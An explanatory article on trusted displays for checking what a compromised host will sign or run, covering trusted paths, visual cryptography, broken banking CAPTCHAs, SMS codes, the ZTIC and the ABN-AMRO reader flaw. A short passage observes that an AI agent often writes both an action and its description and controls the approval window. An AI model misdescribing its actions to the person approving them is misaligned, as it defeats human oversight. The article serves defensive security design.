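# Trusted displays for checking the output of an untrusted machine

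## What a trusted display can tell its reader

A trusted display is a screen, or part of a screen, on which an untrusted computer cannot show or change anything. It lets a person check what a possibly compromised machine is about to sign, send or run. Engineers have worked on such displays for more than thirty years and have built them into card readers for online banking, phones and hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency). Lately they have also used them as approval screens for AI agents.

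Suppose a customer wants to pay 100 euros to Alice from her laptop, but malware controls the laptop. It shows her "pay 100 to Alice" with a confirm button and sends her bank "pay 10,000 to Mallory". When she clicks the button, the bank pays Mallory. She can't detect the switch from the screen, because the malware controls everything shown there and can keep displaying the balance she expects. The laptop is the host, meaning the computer, phone or agent platform that a person uses but does not trust.

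Neither a stronger password nor better encryption on the line to the bank would help her. Even a smart card, a plastic card whose chip holds a secret key and signs payment orders with it, would not protect her. The card has no screen and gets the order from the host, so the host can send it the payment to Mallory and the card will return a valid signature. In a 1996 talk summarised in USENIX's *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments*, Howard Gobioff of Carnegie Mellon University described the shop-counter version, in which the merchant's terminal reports a $100 transaction to the card while displaying something else to the customer. The book *Securing Java* adds that a corrupted PC can record the card's PIN, replay captured messages, or steal the key and sign as its owner. It concludes, "What is needed is a trusted display". Some researchers at the time proposed using the PalmPilot, a pocket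 organiser, as that display.

A card reader can have a small screen and two buttons, wired so that no message from the laptop can draw on the screen or press a button. If the order waiting for a signature is "pay 10,000 to Mallory", the reader shows that order and the customer can press cancel. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for this check to be reliable. Here it includes the card, the reader with its firmware, and the bank's server, but not the laptop. The screen and buttons form a trusted path, which is a link between the customer and the trusted code.

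### The 1985 definition and the secure attention key

The US Department of Defense (1985) defined both terms in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating computers that handle classified data. The trusted computing base is all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. A trusted path is a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

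A channel that malware cannot tamper with is of little use if malware can draw a convincing copy of it, because people will type their passwords into the copy.

The Department required a trusted path only for systems rated B2 or higher, on a scale that ran from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At B2 the path had to cover only login and authentication. At B3 it had to cover any moment when the user needed a sure connection, such as a change of security level, and be "unmistakably distinguishable" from all other paths. B3 also required a trusted computing base small enough for people to analyse and test, which is far easier to achieve in a card reader with a four-line screen and a single function than in a laptop.

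On an ordinary computer, the user opens a trusted path by pressing a secure attention key, a keystroke that only trusted code can receive. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes the attack this guards against, in which an attacker installs a program that looks like the standard Windows sign-in box and captures the password. If the user presses the key first, the trusted code takes over the screen, and the fake box never receives the keystroke.

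The choice of key in Windows was partly an accident. The designers of Windows NT 3.1 wanted a keystroke that no application could intercept, according to Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), and their security architect, Jim Kelly, found only one combination that no application on the market was already using. Ctrl+Alt+Del was free because it rebooted the machine. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* gives the mechanism:

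1. Winlogon, the Windows component that handles logins, registers the keystroke as it starts, before any application can hook it.
2. It creates separate desktops for the one physical screen, including one for the user's programs and one for login and other security dialogs.
3. When the keystroke arrives, it switches the screen to the login desktop.

The separate desktop matters because Windows programs that share a desktop can read and alter one another's windows, as Langweg and Kristiansen point out in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* (2006). Morton's *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (2001) describes a blunter Linux version, a key that kills every program holding the console open, including any fake login screen. Only the superuser, the account with full administrative rights, can reprogram the key.

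Morton also wrote that users need to be taught to press the key before they log in. This is a weakness, because a fake login box can fool someone who forgets to press it. Since Windows 8, Windows has by default not required the keystroke before login, although Microsoft warns on its own policy page that skipping it leaves users open to password interception.

The key would not have protected the payment to Alice anyway. It connects the user to the operating system, so the operating system is part of the trusted computing base, and malware with full control of the laptop also controls the operating system. Langweg and Kristiansen built a protected banking window for Windows using graphics functions meant for games, but their design also depends on an intact operating system. They granted that a separate hardware device could solve the problem, but objected that hardware costs money and is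 slow to distribute to many users.

### Why a person needs a device

Two computers connected by an untrusted network solve a similar problem with digital signatures. The sender computes a signature, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key, and the recipient can check it with the matching public key. Any change to the message makes the signature invalid. If the bank's customer could compute a signature in her head, she would type it next to "pay 100 to Alice", and the laptop could only pass the message on or discard it.

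A reader can't realistically do the arithmetic for a digital signature by hand. Most signature schemes start from a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a text, which changes if any part of the text changes. SHA-256, a common digest method, processes a text in blocks of 64 bytes and puts each block through 64 rounds of mixing. Shirriff (2014), in *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*, did one round by hand in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that pace, "pay 100 to Alice", which fits in one block, would take just under 18 hours, and a report of 20,000 characters, which fills 313 blocks, would take about 233 days without sleep. Practice would speed this up, but one wrong digit ruins the result, and readers of Shirriff's post reported a slip in the single round he had filmed. The signature itself would be harder to compute than the digest. Shirriff expected the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind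 Bitcoin signatures, which involves many multiplications of 32-byte integers (up to 78 digits long), to be "very painful" by hand.

The laptop can't safely do the arithmetic, because if it holds the key, it can sign for Mallory. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) gives a formal model in which people can send, receive, compare and join messages, pick out parts of them and make up random values, but cannot do cryptography without supporting technology.

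Either a device calculates for the reader, or a protocol reduces her part to something people can do, such as recognising a picture or comparing two short strings. In Langweg and Kristiansen's scheme, the customer and the server agree on a short animation when she registers, and a window that doesn't show the animation is fake. A customer with a card reader compares the name and amount on its screen with what she meant to pay. People can also compare two digests, but a match is meaningful only if a trusted machine computed one of them from the text the person read.

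### Channels, digests and binding

Whatever device she uses, its messages may cross channels that an adversary controls. Researchers classify these channels by what the adversary can do on them, and *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) defines four kinds. On an authentic channel, the adversary can read every message but cannot alter or insert any, as with a notice behind locked glass. On a confidential channel, the adversary learns nothing about the messages but can insert others, as anyone can drop a letter into a locked letterbox. A secure channel is both authentic and confidential. On an insecure channel, the adversary can read, alter and insert messages.

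The reader's screen needs to be authentic. Unlike a PIN, it does not have to be confidential, since the laptop already has the order it passed to the reader.

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the adversary can drop or delay messages on every kind of channel, so a trusted display cannot show a warning from the bank that the host never forwarded. In the model of Basin and colleagues, the adversary can also replay old messages on an authentic channel. If a genuine approval to pay Alice 100 is delivered twice, she could be paid twice. To prevent this, designers include a number that is valid only once.

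Binding ties an approval cryptographically to one exact content, so that it is invalid for any other. Let $m$ be the order on the reader's screen, including its single-use number. When the customer presses confirm, the reader computes the digest $H(m)$ and signs it with the secret key $sk$:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(m))$$

The host then forwards an order $m'$ together with $\sigma$. The bank computes $H(m')$ and checks the signature against it. If the host has changed the order, then $m' \neq m$, so the digests differ and the check fails. This holds as long as nobody can feasibly find two different orders with the same digest or forge a signature without the key.

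A plain one-time code contains nothing about the payment it approves, so the host can attach it to any payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses as its template the European rules on remote payments, which link the authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. For orders with more than two fields, the designer also has to fix one standard way of writing each order, because "100" and "100.00" are the same sum but have different digests.

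Binding a signature to a payment does not show the person what she is signing. A passkey, a signing key that people use in place of a password, can sign the digest of a payment, but Kodathala and colleagues note that the device holding the key does not display what it signs. The person sees only what the web page shows. The signature can commit her to paying Mallory 10,000 as firmly as to paying Alice 100, so she needs both a trusted display and a signature bound to what it shows.

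### Fidelity and correctness

With the pair in place, the customer has fidelity, which means that what she reads is exactly what the reader will sign and the bank will execute. Whether the content itself is true, safe or free of defects is a separate property, correctness. The Department of Defense glossary already used the narrower idea in 1985, when it defined data integrity as data being the same as in the source documents and not having been altered or destroyed. By this definition, a perfect copy of an incorrect source document still has integrity.

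Suppose Mallory sends the customer an invoice for 10,000 euros for roof repairs that nobody carried out. The customer believes it and enters the payment herself. The reader shows "pay 10,000 to Mallory", she confirms, and the bank makes exactly that payment. She loses the money even though every component worked.

A trusted display can also show a programmer the exact lines of a change before she merges it into the shared program. Suppose one line is `for (i = 0; i <= n; i++)`, which is meant to step through a list of n items numbered from 0 to n − 1. Because it uses `<=` instead of `<`, the loop runs once too often and reads past the end of the list. The display reproduces the line character for character and the digest matches, so the bug will be merged unless she spots it.

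Fidelity is still worth having here because it at least ensures that she judges the lines that end up in the program. Without it, the host could show her the correct loop and merge the faulty one, however carefully she checked. Fidelity doesn't ensure that she judges well, and people who prove theorems about approval tend to leave that question out. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude from their model whether a person interprets a request correctly and whether she merely rubber-stamps it. Kodathala and colleagues likewise exclude a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays accurately.

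That omission is more serious with AI agents, programs that send email, move money and edit code on someone's behalf. The malware on the laptop changed an order that the customer had composed herself, so she could check the display against her memory. An agent often writes both the content and its description, and it usually controls the chat window or terminal where the person approves. Engineers can move the approval to a screen the agent can't control and have trusted code write the description. But the agent will still have written the report or the code change, so the person has no original in mind to compare it with.

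## Checks for people without a trusted screen, 1990 to 2010

Smart cards in the 1990s had no screen, and adding one would have made them more expensive and perhaps easier to break open. So for about twenty years, researchers looked for ways to get a reliable message from the card to its owner through a host that could alter it.

In *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1990) started from an ideal smart card, with its own keyboard, display and clock and enough computing power for public-key cryptography. Nobody sold one, so they removed parts and worked out what the owner would lose. In their example, the owner logs in at a workstation, and her card signs a certificate that lets the workstation act for her for a limited time, for instance to open her files on a server.

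A card without a clock has to get the time from the workstation. If the workstation supplies a false time, the card may sign a certificate for a date far in the future, and the workstation can use it long after the card is gone. The owner could check the time on the card's display, but Abadi and colleagues expected that she "will probably not check very carefully".

If the card has no keyboard, the owner types her PIN into the workstation, which can record it for a thief or use it several times while the card is in the slot. Jim Saxe found a way to prevent this. Suppose the PIN is 2495 and the card displays a random number, 7391. The owner uses two keys on the workstation, one that adds 1 to the current digit and one that moves to the next. She presses "plus" five times to change the 7 to a 2 (9 wraps around to 0), once to change the 3 to a 4, not at all for the 9, and four times to change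 the 1 to a 5. The workstation can record only 5, 1, 0, 4, which is useless to anyone who cannot see the card's display, and the card shows a different number next time.

A missing display is harder to compensate for, because the card can no longer show the owner which machine she is dealing with. Abadi and colleagues thought a single light could partly replace the display. In one of their cheaper designs, the card "will sign anything the workstation gives it", and other computers accept the signature only with a certificate from a trusted agent, a physically protected machine that has checked the workstation. This is enough for login, where the danger is an unsuitable workstation, but not for a payment, because the agent cannot check whether the owner meant to pay Alice or Mallory.

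### How one bit can be enough

In a 1996 paper published by USENIX, Gobioff, Sean Smith, J. D. Tygar and Bennet Yee asked what is the least a card needs to make a payment safely. They call a channel trusted if the recipient can be sure who sent a message and that it is intact and recent. A trusted channel is therefore an authentic channel that also protects against replayed messages.

A card with a trusted output, such as a small screen, needs only one bit of trusted input, a yes or no that the host cannot fake. The customer types "pay 100 to Alice" on the merchant's terminal, and the card displays the order it received. The card must not sign until she has had time to read the display. If it reads "pay 10,000 to Mallory", she pulls the card out of the slot, and no software can push it back in. If she leaves the card in, it has in effect received her whole order over a trusted channel, although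 she typed it on a machine she doesn't trust.

The argument also works in reverse, for a card with a keypad and one light. The customer types what the terminal displays into the keypad, and the light shows whether it matches what the card holds. Neither arrangement stops a thief, because the bit comes from whoever has the card. Basin and colleagues later worked out in general which combinations of channels are sufficient.

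A card with no screen, keypad or light can still use a secret that it shares with its owner. Gobioff and colleagues mentioned a large codebook, which would let the card and its owner compose messages that the host could neither read nor forge, but they thought most people could not use one from memory. A year later, in *Visual Authentication and Identification*, Naor and Pinkas described a kind of transparent codebook that people can use by looking through it.

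### Messages that appear under a transparency

They started from visual cryptography, which Naor and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1994. It splits a black-and-white picture into two sheets of dots that each look like noise. The customer carries one sheet as a printed transparency, and the card sends the other to the host's screen. When she lays the transparency over the screen, the picture appears.

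Each pixel of the picture becomes a square of four dots, two black and two clear, which can be arranged in six ways. For every pixel, the card's issuer picks one of the six at random and prints it on the transparency. To show a white pixel, the card sends the same arrangement to the screen. To show a black one, it sends the opposite arrangement, with black dots wherever the transparency is clear.

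| Transparency (top row / bottom row) | Screen | Both together | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ■■ / □□ | ■■ / □□ | ■■ / □□ | half black, which counts as white |
| ■■ / □□ | □□ / ■■ | ■■ / ■■ | black |

Each sheet alone is random, so an eavesdropper who has only the dots on the screen learns nothing about the picture. This makes the channel confidential but not authentic. Suppose malware has sent the card the order "pay 10,000 to Mallory" and, to hide this, has to show the customer "pay 100 to Alice". It intercepts the card's dots and, at every pixel where the two texts differ, swaps the arrangement for its opposite. This turns white pixels black and black pixels white, so under the transparency the customer reads "pay 100 to Alice". The malware can do this without the transparency because it needs only the original text, which it wrote itself. Naor and Pinkas point out that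 any straightforward use of a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) has the same flaw.

A secure scheme must therefore leave the attacker unsure about something on the transparency even when he knows the message. The customer receives the transparency once, over a private channel. After that, the attacker controls everything that reaches the screen and may have unlimited computing power. Naor and Pinkas also assume that no hidden camera sees the transparency and that the image stays still once the customer lays the transparency on the screen. Printing the image first would keep it still, but they thought a printer might be too expensive for something like a vending machine. A solid frame can keep the two sheets aligned.

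Instead of swapping arrangements, the attacker can more crudely display squares with four black dots, which look black under any transparency, and squares with none, which look white. If the customer overlooked these illegal squares, the malware could show any text it wanted. The proofs therefore need an assumption about how many she can overlook. Naor and Pinkas suggest that she first hold up two chessboard-patterned transparencies in turn, each covering every other square, because illegal squares stand out better when their neighbours are black.

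They also define two levels of security. At the stronger level, $p$ is the highest chance that the customer accepts any message other than the one the card sent. At the weaker level, $p$ is the highest chance that she accepts one particular false message, fixed in advance. The weaker level is enough for payments, because she knows what she meant to pay and the malware has to produce exactly that text.

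### Black areas, a hidden box and shades of grey

The simplest method divides the transparency into two areas. One shows the message and the other comes out completely black, and the issuer chooses at random which is which. To change the message undetected, the malware has to swap dots in the message area but none in the black area, where any swap lets light through. Both areas look like noise on the screen, so the malware has to guess, and the customer catches the change half the time.

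The issuer can use $k$ areas and make any selection of them message areas, as long as there is at least one. The same text appears in every message area, and the rest are black. Each area can be either kind, but they can't all be black, so there are $2^k - 1$ possible selections. The malware has to change exactly the message areas. If it misses one, the copies disagree, and if it touches a black area, white dots appear. Its chance of success is therefore

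$$p \le \frac{1}{2^k - 1}.$$

With seven areas this is 1 in 127, and with ten it is 1 in 1,023. The customer must be able to spot any white dot in a black area and compare up to $k$ copies of the text. She must also notice illegal squares when there are as many of them as pixels that differ between the true and false texts. These tasks are fairly easy, and the method meets the stronger definition of security. Its drawback is that every area must be large enough for the whole message.

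Naor and Pinkas's second method hides the position of the message. The issuer draws a thin rectangle at a random place on the transparency. The message appears in white inside the rectangle, and the rest of the picture is black. If the picture has $r$ rows and $c$ columns of pixels, and the rectangle has $r'$ rows and $c'$ columns, the rectangle can be in $(r-r')(c-c')$ equally likely positions. If the customer would notice even one wrong pixel, the malware succeeds only if it guesses the exact position.

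Real eyesight is less sharp, so the bound includes two allowances. The first, $t$, is the largest number of wrong pixels with which she might still take the picture for the false text. The other, $t'$, is the largest number of illegal squares she might overlook. The malware's chance is then at most

$$p = \frac{4(t + t')}{(r-r')(c-c')}.$$

In a picture of 200 by 300 pixels, a box of 20 by 100 pixels, which holds two lines of about 16 small letters, has 180 × 200 = 36,000 possible positions. If the customer may overlook 40 wrong pixels and 5 illegal squares, $p$ is 4 × 45 / 36,000 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If she may overlook ten times as many of each, $p$ is 1 in 20. The transparency needs 400 by 600 dots, so for a screen with 96 dots to the inch it would be about 11 by 16 centimetres, roughly the size of a postcard. The proof covers only a false text fixed in advance, so it applies better to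 someone checking a payment she has just typed than to someone reading a message for the first time.

With the black-and-grey method, an attacker who changes a pixel can't be sure of the result. A grey pixel has three of its four dots black when the sheets are overlaid. The card sends the message twice, in black letters on grey and in grey letters on black, and the customer checks that the two copies agree.

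The malware can easily turn a black pixel grey. The transparency has the opposite arrangement to the screen there, so the malware replaces the screen's arrangement with one that overlaps the transparency's in a single dot. Turning a grey pixel black is harder. The screen and the transparency share exactly one black dot, which could be either of the screen's two, and the transparency's other black dot could be in either of the two remaining positions. Each of these four equally likely arrangements needs a different replacement, so the malware succeeds with probability 1/4. It has to turn grey into black in one copy to add a pixel to a letter, and in the other copy to remove one. If the customer had perfect eyesight, a change of ten pixels would succeed with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, less than one in a million.

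Naor and Pinkas prove that the chance is still exponentially small for ordinary eyesight if any two texts with different meanings differ by sufficiently more pixels than the customer may overlook. This method also meets the stronger definition, but its contrast is lower because black and grey differ by one dot in four, while black and white differ by two.

The condition on differing pixels is easier to meet for a payment order than for a long text. A designer can print an amount in figures so large that 100 and 700 differ in hundreds of pixels. In small type they differ in perhaps a dozen, and a reader probably overlooks more stray pixels on a full page than in a single line. Size is also a problem, since at 6 by 10 pixels a character, two copies of a 20,000-character report would take about eleven A4 sheets of transparency on the same screen.

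### Using a transparency more than once

A transparency made for any of these methods is safe for only one message. If the malware records two screens made for the same hidden-box transparency, it can compare their dots. The two pictures have the same colour where the dot arrangements match and different colours where they are opposite. If the texts differ, the comparison shows their outlines and reveals the position of the box.

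Naor and Pinkas extend the hidden-box method to several messages. The issuer draws a grid of boxes on one transparency, starting from a secret random point, and each new message goes into the next box. The card fills the rest of the screen with random dots, so a recorded screen does not reveal where the grid lies. If the starting point can be in any of $r_0$ rows and $c_0$ columns, the bound for each message is

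$$p = \frac{4(t + t')}{r_0 c_0}.$$

With 180 rows and 200 columns, the chance in the earlier example stays at 1 in 200. A transparency of 280 by 400 pixels can then hold ten messages in a grid of boxes with five rows and two columns. Ten separate transparencies would need more than five times that area.

Naor and Pinkas also propose a transparency with which the customer can prove who she is. It has $N$ squares, each in one of ten random colours. The bank sends a screen that is black except at $d$ places, and she replies with the colours she sees there. An attacker who has watched $\ell$ such exchanges knows the colours of at most $d\ell$ squares and has to guess the others, so he can expect to succeed with probability

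$$\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9 d \ell}{10 N}\right)^d.$$

With 1,800 squares and five questions at a time, the chance is still only about 1 in 3,000 after forty exchanges. The reply identifies the customer but is not tied to a particular order, so malware could pass the bank's question on to her while a payment to Mallory is waiting. For orders, Naor and Pinkas suggest an echo like that of Gobioff and colleagues. The bank returns the order it received as an authenticated picture, and the customer acknowledges it with a password. She would need a new password each time because the malware records what she types.

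### Electronic layers, cameras and signatures on condition

In *Visual Crypto Displays Enabling Secure Communications* (2003), Tuyls, Kevenaar and colleagues replaced the transparency with a small electronic display that could be part of a credit card. The display needs very little computing power, and their protocols also let the user reply securely. It can show a new random pattern for every message, so it doesn't run out the way a printed sheet does. But users have to trust its chip and its manufacturer. Naor and Pinkas had seen it as an advantage of transparencies that people could make their own without depending on a hardware supplier.

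Clarke and colleagues (2002) proposed that the user carry a device that monitors the untrusted screen through a camera and checks the picture against what a trusted computer sent. The user no longer has to inspect dots, but she relies on the camera capturing the same picture she sees.

*Mitigating the untrusted terminal problem using conditional signatures* (Berta, Buttyán and Vajda, 2004) describes a scheme in which the user checks signatures later, on a machine she trusts, instead of at the terminal. A terminal in a shop can get a signature on a document she never saw, so her card makes its signatures conditional. When she reviews them, she can confirm the ones she intended and repudiate the others. The first version of the scheme relied on a trusted third party that could link each signer to the intended recipient. Berta, Buttyán and Vajda considered this a serious threat to privacy and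 extended the scheme to keep that information from the third party.

The recipient of a conditional signature has to wait until the deadline to know whether it is valid. A jeweller who hands over a watch in exchange for one may learn that evening that it is void. A seller who ships goods a week after the order loses little by waiting. The buyer can read the whole document at home, however long it is, but needs access to a trustworthy machine before the deadline.

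### Pictures that machines could not read

Several designers tried to do without the transparency by relying on tasks that people can do but computers can't. Websites use such tasks, called CAPTCHAs, to keep programs out, and the task is usually to read a line of distorted text. A card or a bank could put an order into a picture of distorted text, which the customer could read but malware could neither read nor convincingly change.

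In *KHAP* (2004), King, dos Santos and Xuan objected that users have to carry a transparency and can use it safely only a few times. They preferred a secret that the user can remember. In their example, a voter at a public terminal has agreed on the word "cows" with her smart card. She votes yes in a referendum, and the card returns a computer-generated scene of cows in a field spelling out "1 yes". She then writes in Mickey Mouse for an office, but the terminal sends the card a vote for Donald Duck. The card returns a picture of a cow branded with "2 Donald Duck". The terminal hides this picture and displays "Mickey Mouse" next to some sheep, but the voter notices that there is no cow. She later votes again from another terminal, and the new vote replaces the false one.

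For signing documents, the secret can be a synthetic voice that the owner has learned to recognise. The card reads the document aloud in this voice, waits thirty seconds after the recording ends, and then releases the signature unless the owner has pulled the card out. Whether she pulls it out is her one trusted bit, the same as in the scheme of Gobioff and colleagues. Listening works for a memo but would be slow for a long report.

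King and colleagues define security with one requirement for people and one for programs. People must be able to tell, with a stated probability, when two pictures come from clearly different secrets. Programs must be unable, within a stated time, to turn the picture of one message into a picture of another without people noticing. For extra protection, the card can put the message into a simple code before drawing it. If the agreed categories are fruits and cities, for instance, it can write "apples" for yes and "Atlanta" for no. King and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that a task will stay hard for machines. King and dos Santos developed the keyed scenes further in 2005.

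Saarland University's *Visual Authentication of Digital Documents* describes a related project by Fischer and Herfet. A secure module, such as a smart card, adds a watermark to the document it is about to sign and sends the document back to the user, who knows what the watermark should look like. The module can use an animated CAPTCHA as the watermark, or it can use visual cryptography. According to the university, visual cryptography can be made perfectly secure but is less convenient, whereas the animation is easy to use but safe only as long as pattern recognition is poor. By 2018, researchers were working on programs to read such animations, including Shah, Shaikh and Arain in *Reading the Moving Text in Animated Text-Based CAPTCHAs*.

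### How the banks' pictures failed

Banks liked such pictures because they needed no special hardware. About 800 German banks used the same scheme, which Li, Shah and colleagues broke in *Breaking e-Banking CAPTCHAs* (2010). Each customer had a paper list of numbered one-time codes. When she ordered a payment, the bank sent her a picture that repeated the amount and the payee's account and gave the number of the code to enter, such as 158. The background contained a random grid and her birthday in large tilted digits, which were meant to prove that the picture came from the bank.

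Malware that had redirected the payment to Mallory had to make the picture show the payment to Alice. Li and colleagues wrote a program that did this in four steps:

1. It sorted the pixels by brightness into text, birthday, grid and background.
2. It found the line with the payment details, for instance by how heavy the type was.
3. It erased this line and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels, treating the grid lines separately so that they did not look broken.
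4. It wrote in the payment that the customer expected to see.

They tried it on 100 pictures from real accounts and saw no distortion in any of the forgeries. Each forgery took about a quarter of a second on a laptop with 2 gigabytes of memory. A customer who saw such a picture would have entered code 158, and the bank would have paid Mallory because the code was not bound to the payment.

This program never read the birthday, so the shared secret made no difference. A second program read it correctly in all 100 cases and could then redraw the whole picture. Li and colleagues add that digits that were harder to read would not have helped much, since malware could send the birthday once to a person, such as a website visitor who takes it for an ordinary login puzzle. The scheme therefore depended on the attacker having both weak software and no human help.

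One large Chinese bank used a better code, made up of four coloured digits from the payee's account number, so the code depended on the payment. If malware sent a payment to Mallory but showed the customer a picture with Alice's account number, the customer would type digits that did not match the payment. Li and colleagues therefore had their program read the coloured digits in the bank's picture and send them to the bank without involving the customer, so the code was no longer evidence that a person had seen the payment. They broke all three payment schemes they found, along with 41 login schemes, with success rates at or close to 100 percent, and advised banks to use something else.

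### Why better image software leaves the transparency alone

Current AI models can read distorted text, recognise cows and replace the words on a sign, so each of these schemes relied on at least one assumption that no longer holds. The German banks assumed that software could not replace a line of text without leaving visible traces. The Chinese bank's code and Fischer and Herfet's moving watermark depended on software being unable to read. King and colleagues needed both assumptions. A program that recognises the cows can learn the voter's secret from a single picture and draw new cows around any vote. A program that edits well doesn't need the secret, since it can leave the cow in place and change the name branded on it. The extra code helps only until the malware works out which words stand for which votes.

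All of these pictures show the secret, or something that proves knowledge of it, to anyone who can see well enough. With visual cryptography, the screen shows only random dots and the secret stays on the transparency. Naor and Pinkas already assume that the attacker knows the message and has unlimited computing power, so their proofs still hold if his image recognition improves. He still has 36,000 positions to choose from in the hidden-box example, and his chance of turning a grey pixel black in the black-and-grey method is still one in four.

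A camera that sees the transparency would defeat the scheme, and cameras are far more common now than in 1997. The other weak point is the customer's eyesight. Naor and Pinkas said that experiments could verify their assumptions about it. They left open which human abilities are easy to verify and whether counting wrong pixels is the best way to measure how similar two pictures look. An attacker with a good model of human vision could search for the wrong pixels that people are most likely to miss. A designer who measured $t$ and $t'$ with randomly placed errors would then set them too low, and the true chance of forgery could be higher than the calculated $p$.

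## Confirmation devices for online banking, 2000 to 2018

By 2010, when Li and colleagues advised banks to give up their confirmation pictures, IBM's research laboratory in Zurich had already built a device whose security did not depend on what malware could read. *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel* (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008) presented it as a cheap USB device that has a display and uses the customer's computer only to relay data. IBM also called it the Zone Trusted Information Channel, or ZTIC. According to IBM's description in ERCIM News, it is about the size of a memory stick and needs little more than a processor, some memory, a small display, and OK and Cancel buttons.

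Banks normally encrypt their web traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. The encrypted connection ends in the browser, so malware there can change an order before the browser encrypts it. With a ZTIC, the connection from the bank ends inside the device. A relay program on the laptop passes the browser's traffic through it, and as jmason.ie's *IBM's ZTIC* (2008) explains, this program connects only to banking sites set in advance. The payment to Alice then goes as follows:

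1. The customer types "pay 100 to Alice" in her browser. Malware changes the order to "pay 10,000 to Mallory" but leaves her page as it was.
2. The relay program hands the altered order to the ZTIC, which scans all traffic for money transfers. It finds this one, holds it back and shows the payee and the amount on its own display.
3. The customer reads "10,000 to Mallory" and presses Cancel, so the bank never executes the payment.

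If the display shows the right payment and the customer presses OK, the ZTIC sends the order through its encrypted connection. The encrypted data passes through the laptop, but if malware changes any of it, the bank's computer detects the change and rejects the data. Malware can still show her a false balance afterwards, because she reads the bank's pages in the browser.

Malware that has recorded a customer's password could try to bypass the ZTIC and log in to the bank directly. The bank can block payments made this way by accepting them only over connections authenticated with a private key stored on the device. The ZTIC must also recognise every kind of payment order the bank accepts, because it forwards all other traffic without asking the customer to confirm it. Its trusted computing base therefore includes a full TLS program and a program that interprets web traffic, which is much more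 software than a card reader needs.

*A new approach to Internet banking* (Johnson, 2008), from Cambridge, proposed a simpler device with a display, two buttons and secret keys shared with the bank. Price mattered to the banks. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports that the Swiss bank UBS sold the ZTIC to customers for 50 euros, while a common German card reader cost 15. Readers built to an older European standard, FINREAD, cost over 200 euros, and few banks, if any, adopted them.

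### Codes by text message

Many banks used their customers' own mobile phones as a second screen. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes the usual procedure. The bank receives an order from the customer's laptop and sends her a text message with the amount, the payee's account number and a single-use code. She compares the details with the payment she intended and types the code into the laptop. If malware has changed the order, the message shows the attacker's account, because the bank reports what it received. The malware on the laptop can't alter the message, which travels over the phone network.

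Typing the code approves the payment, as pressing OK does on the ZTIC. The code passes through the infected laptop, but this is harmless if the bank accepts it only for the payment described in the message. But the code must stay secret until the customer has decided, because anyone who reads it can approve the payment. A ZTIC sends no such code to the laptop or the phone.

This difference matters once malware controls the phone too. In 2012, criminals used malware called Eurograbber to steal more than 36 million euros from 30,000 customers of several European banks. The malware first infected the customer's PC and waited for her to visit her bank's site. According to *Bypassing Two-Factor Authentication*, it then added a request for her phone number to the page, disguised as a security upgrade. Alhanahnah and Chadwick report that this let the attackers install malware on the phone as well.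 When the PC malware ordered a payment, the phone malware intercepted the bank's text message and relayed the code back to the PC. The customer did not see the message or decide whether to approve the payment.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick calculated that even if only a tenth of the eurozone's 332 million people banked online, the theft would come to about one euro per customer. They concluded that a new device was unlikely to succeed if it cost more than the 15-euro reader.

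Exploiting the text-message scheme's weakness requires an attacker to infect two machines. Banks gave up part of this protection when they let customers order and confirm a payment on the same phone, as the German savings banks did with pushTAN, which Haupert and Müller examined in *AppTAN (In)Security*. Their later paper, *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* (2018), demonstrates an attack that altered payments in the confirmation apps of Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Norisbank. They considered the danger greatest when the banking app and the confirmation app run on one device. Malware in control of that device can manipulate both the order and the screen on which the customer checks it.

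### The ABN-AMRO reader

A separate device can also fail if its designers give the host computer too much control over it. ABN-AMRO, a Dutch bank with 6.8 million customers, issued a card reader with a keypad and a 68-character display, which customers could connect to their computers by USB. The manufacturer advertised it as the most secure device of its kind. *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) showed that malware on the computer could get a signature for a payment the customer had not approved.

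Blom and colleagues state two rules for a card reader with a display. The text on the display must be part of what the card signs, and the card must sign only after the customer has agreed. The ABN-AMRO reader followed the first rule. When Blom and colleagues changed the displayed text, the data the card received for signing also changed.

The reader broke the second rule because the laptop controlled when it requested the signature. When the customer pressed OK, the reader reported this to the laptop and waited for an instruction to fetch the signature from the card. Malware could send that instruction without waiting for her to press OK, and the payment details then disappeared from the display in less than a second. The card could sign because she had entered her PIN at the start. Blom and colleagues carried out the attack in a real banking session, and the bank confirmed it from its logs.

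The reader could also show a message too long for its display, one screen at a time, and Blom and colleagues suspect that this feature led to the flaw. Pressing OK could mean "show me the next part" or "sign". The reader could not distinguish between the two, so the designers left the decision to the laptop. In a safe design, the device controls the whole sequence. It must track when it has shown the last screen, and release a signature for exactly the text shown only after the user then presses the device's own button.

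Changing the laptop's software could not repair the flaw, since malware could replace that software. The supplier had to develop a new version of the reader, for release during 2012. Blom and colleagues point out that the reader had so few states and accepted so few types of message that testers could have tried every type in every state. Such testing would have exposed the flaw, and being able to do it is a practical benefit of keeping the trusted computing base small.

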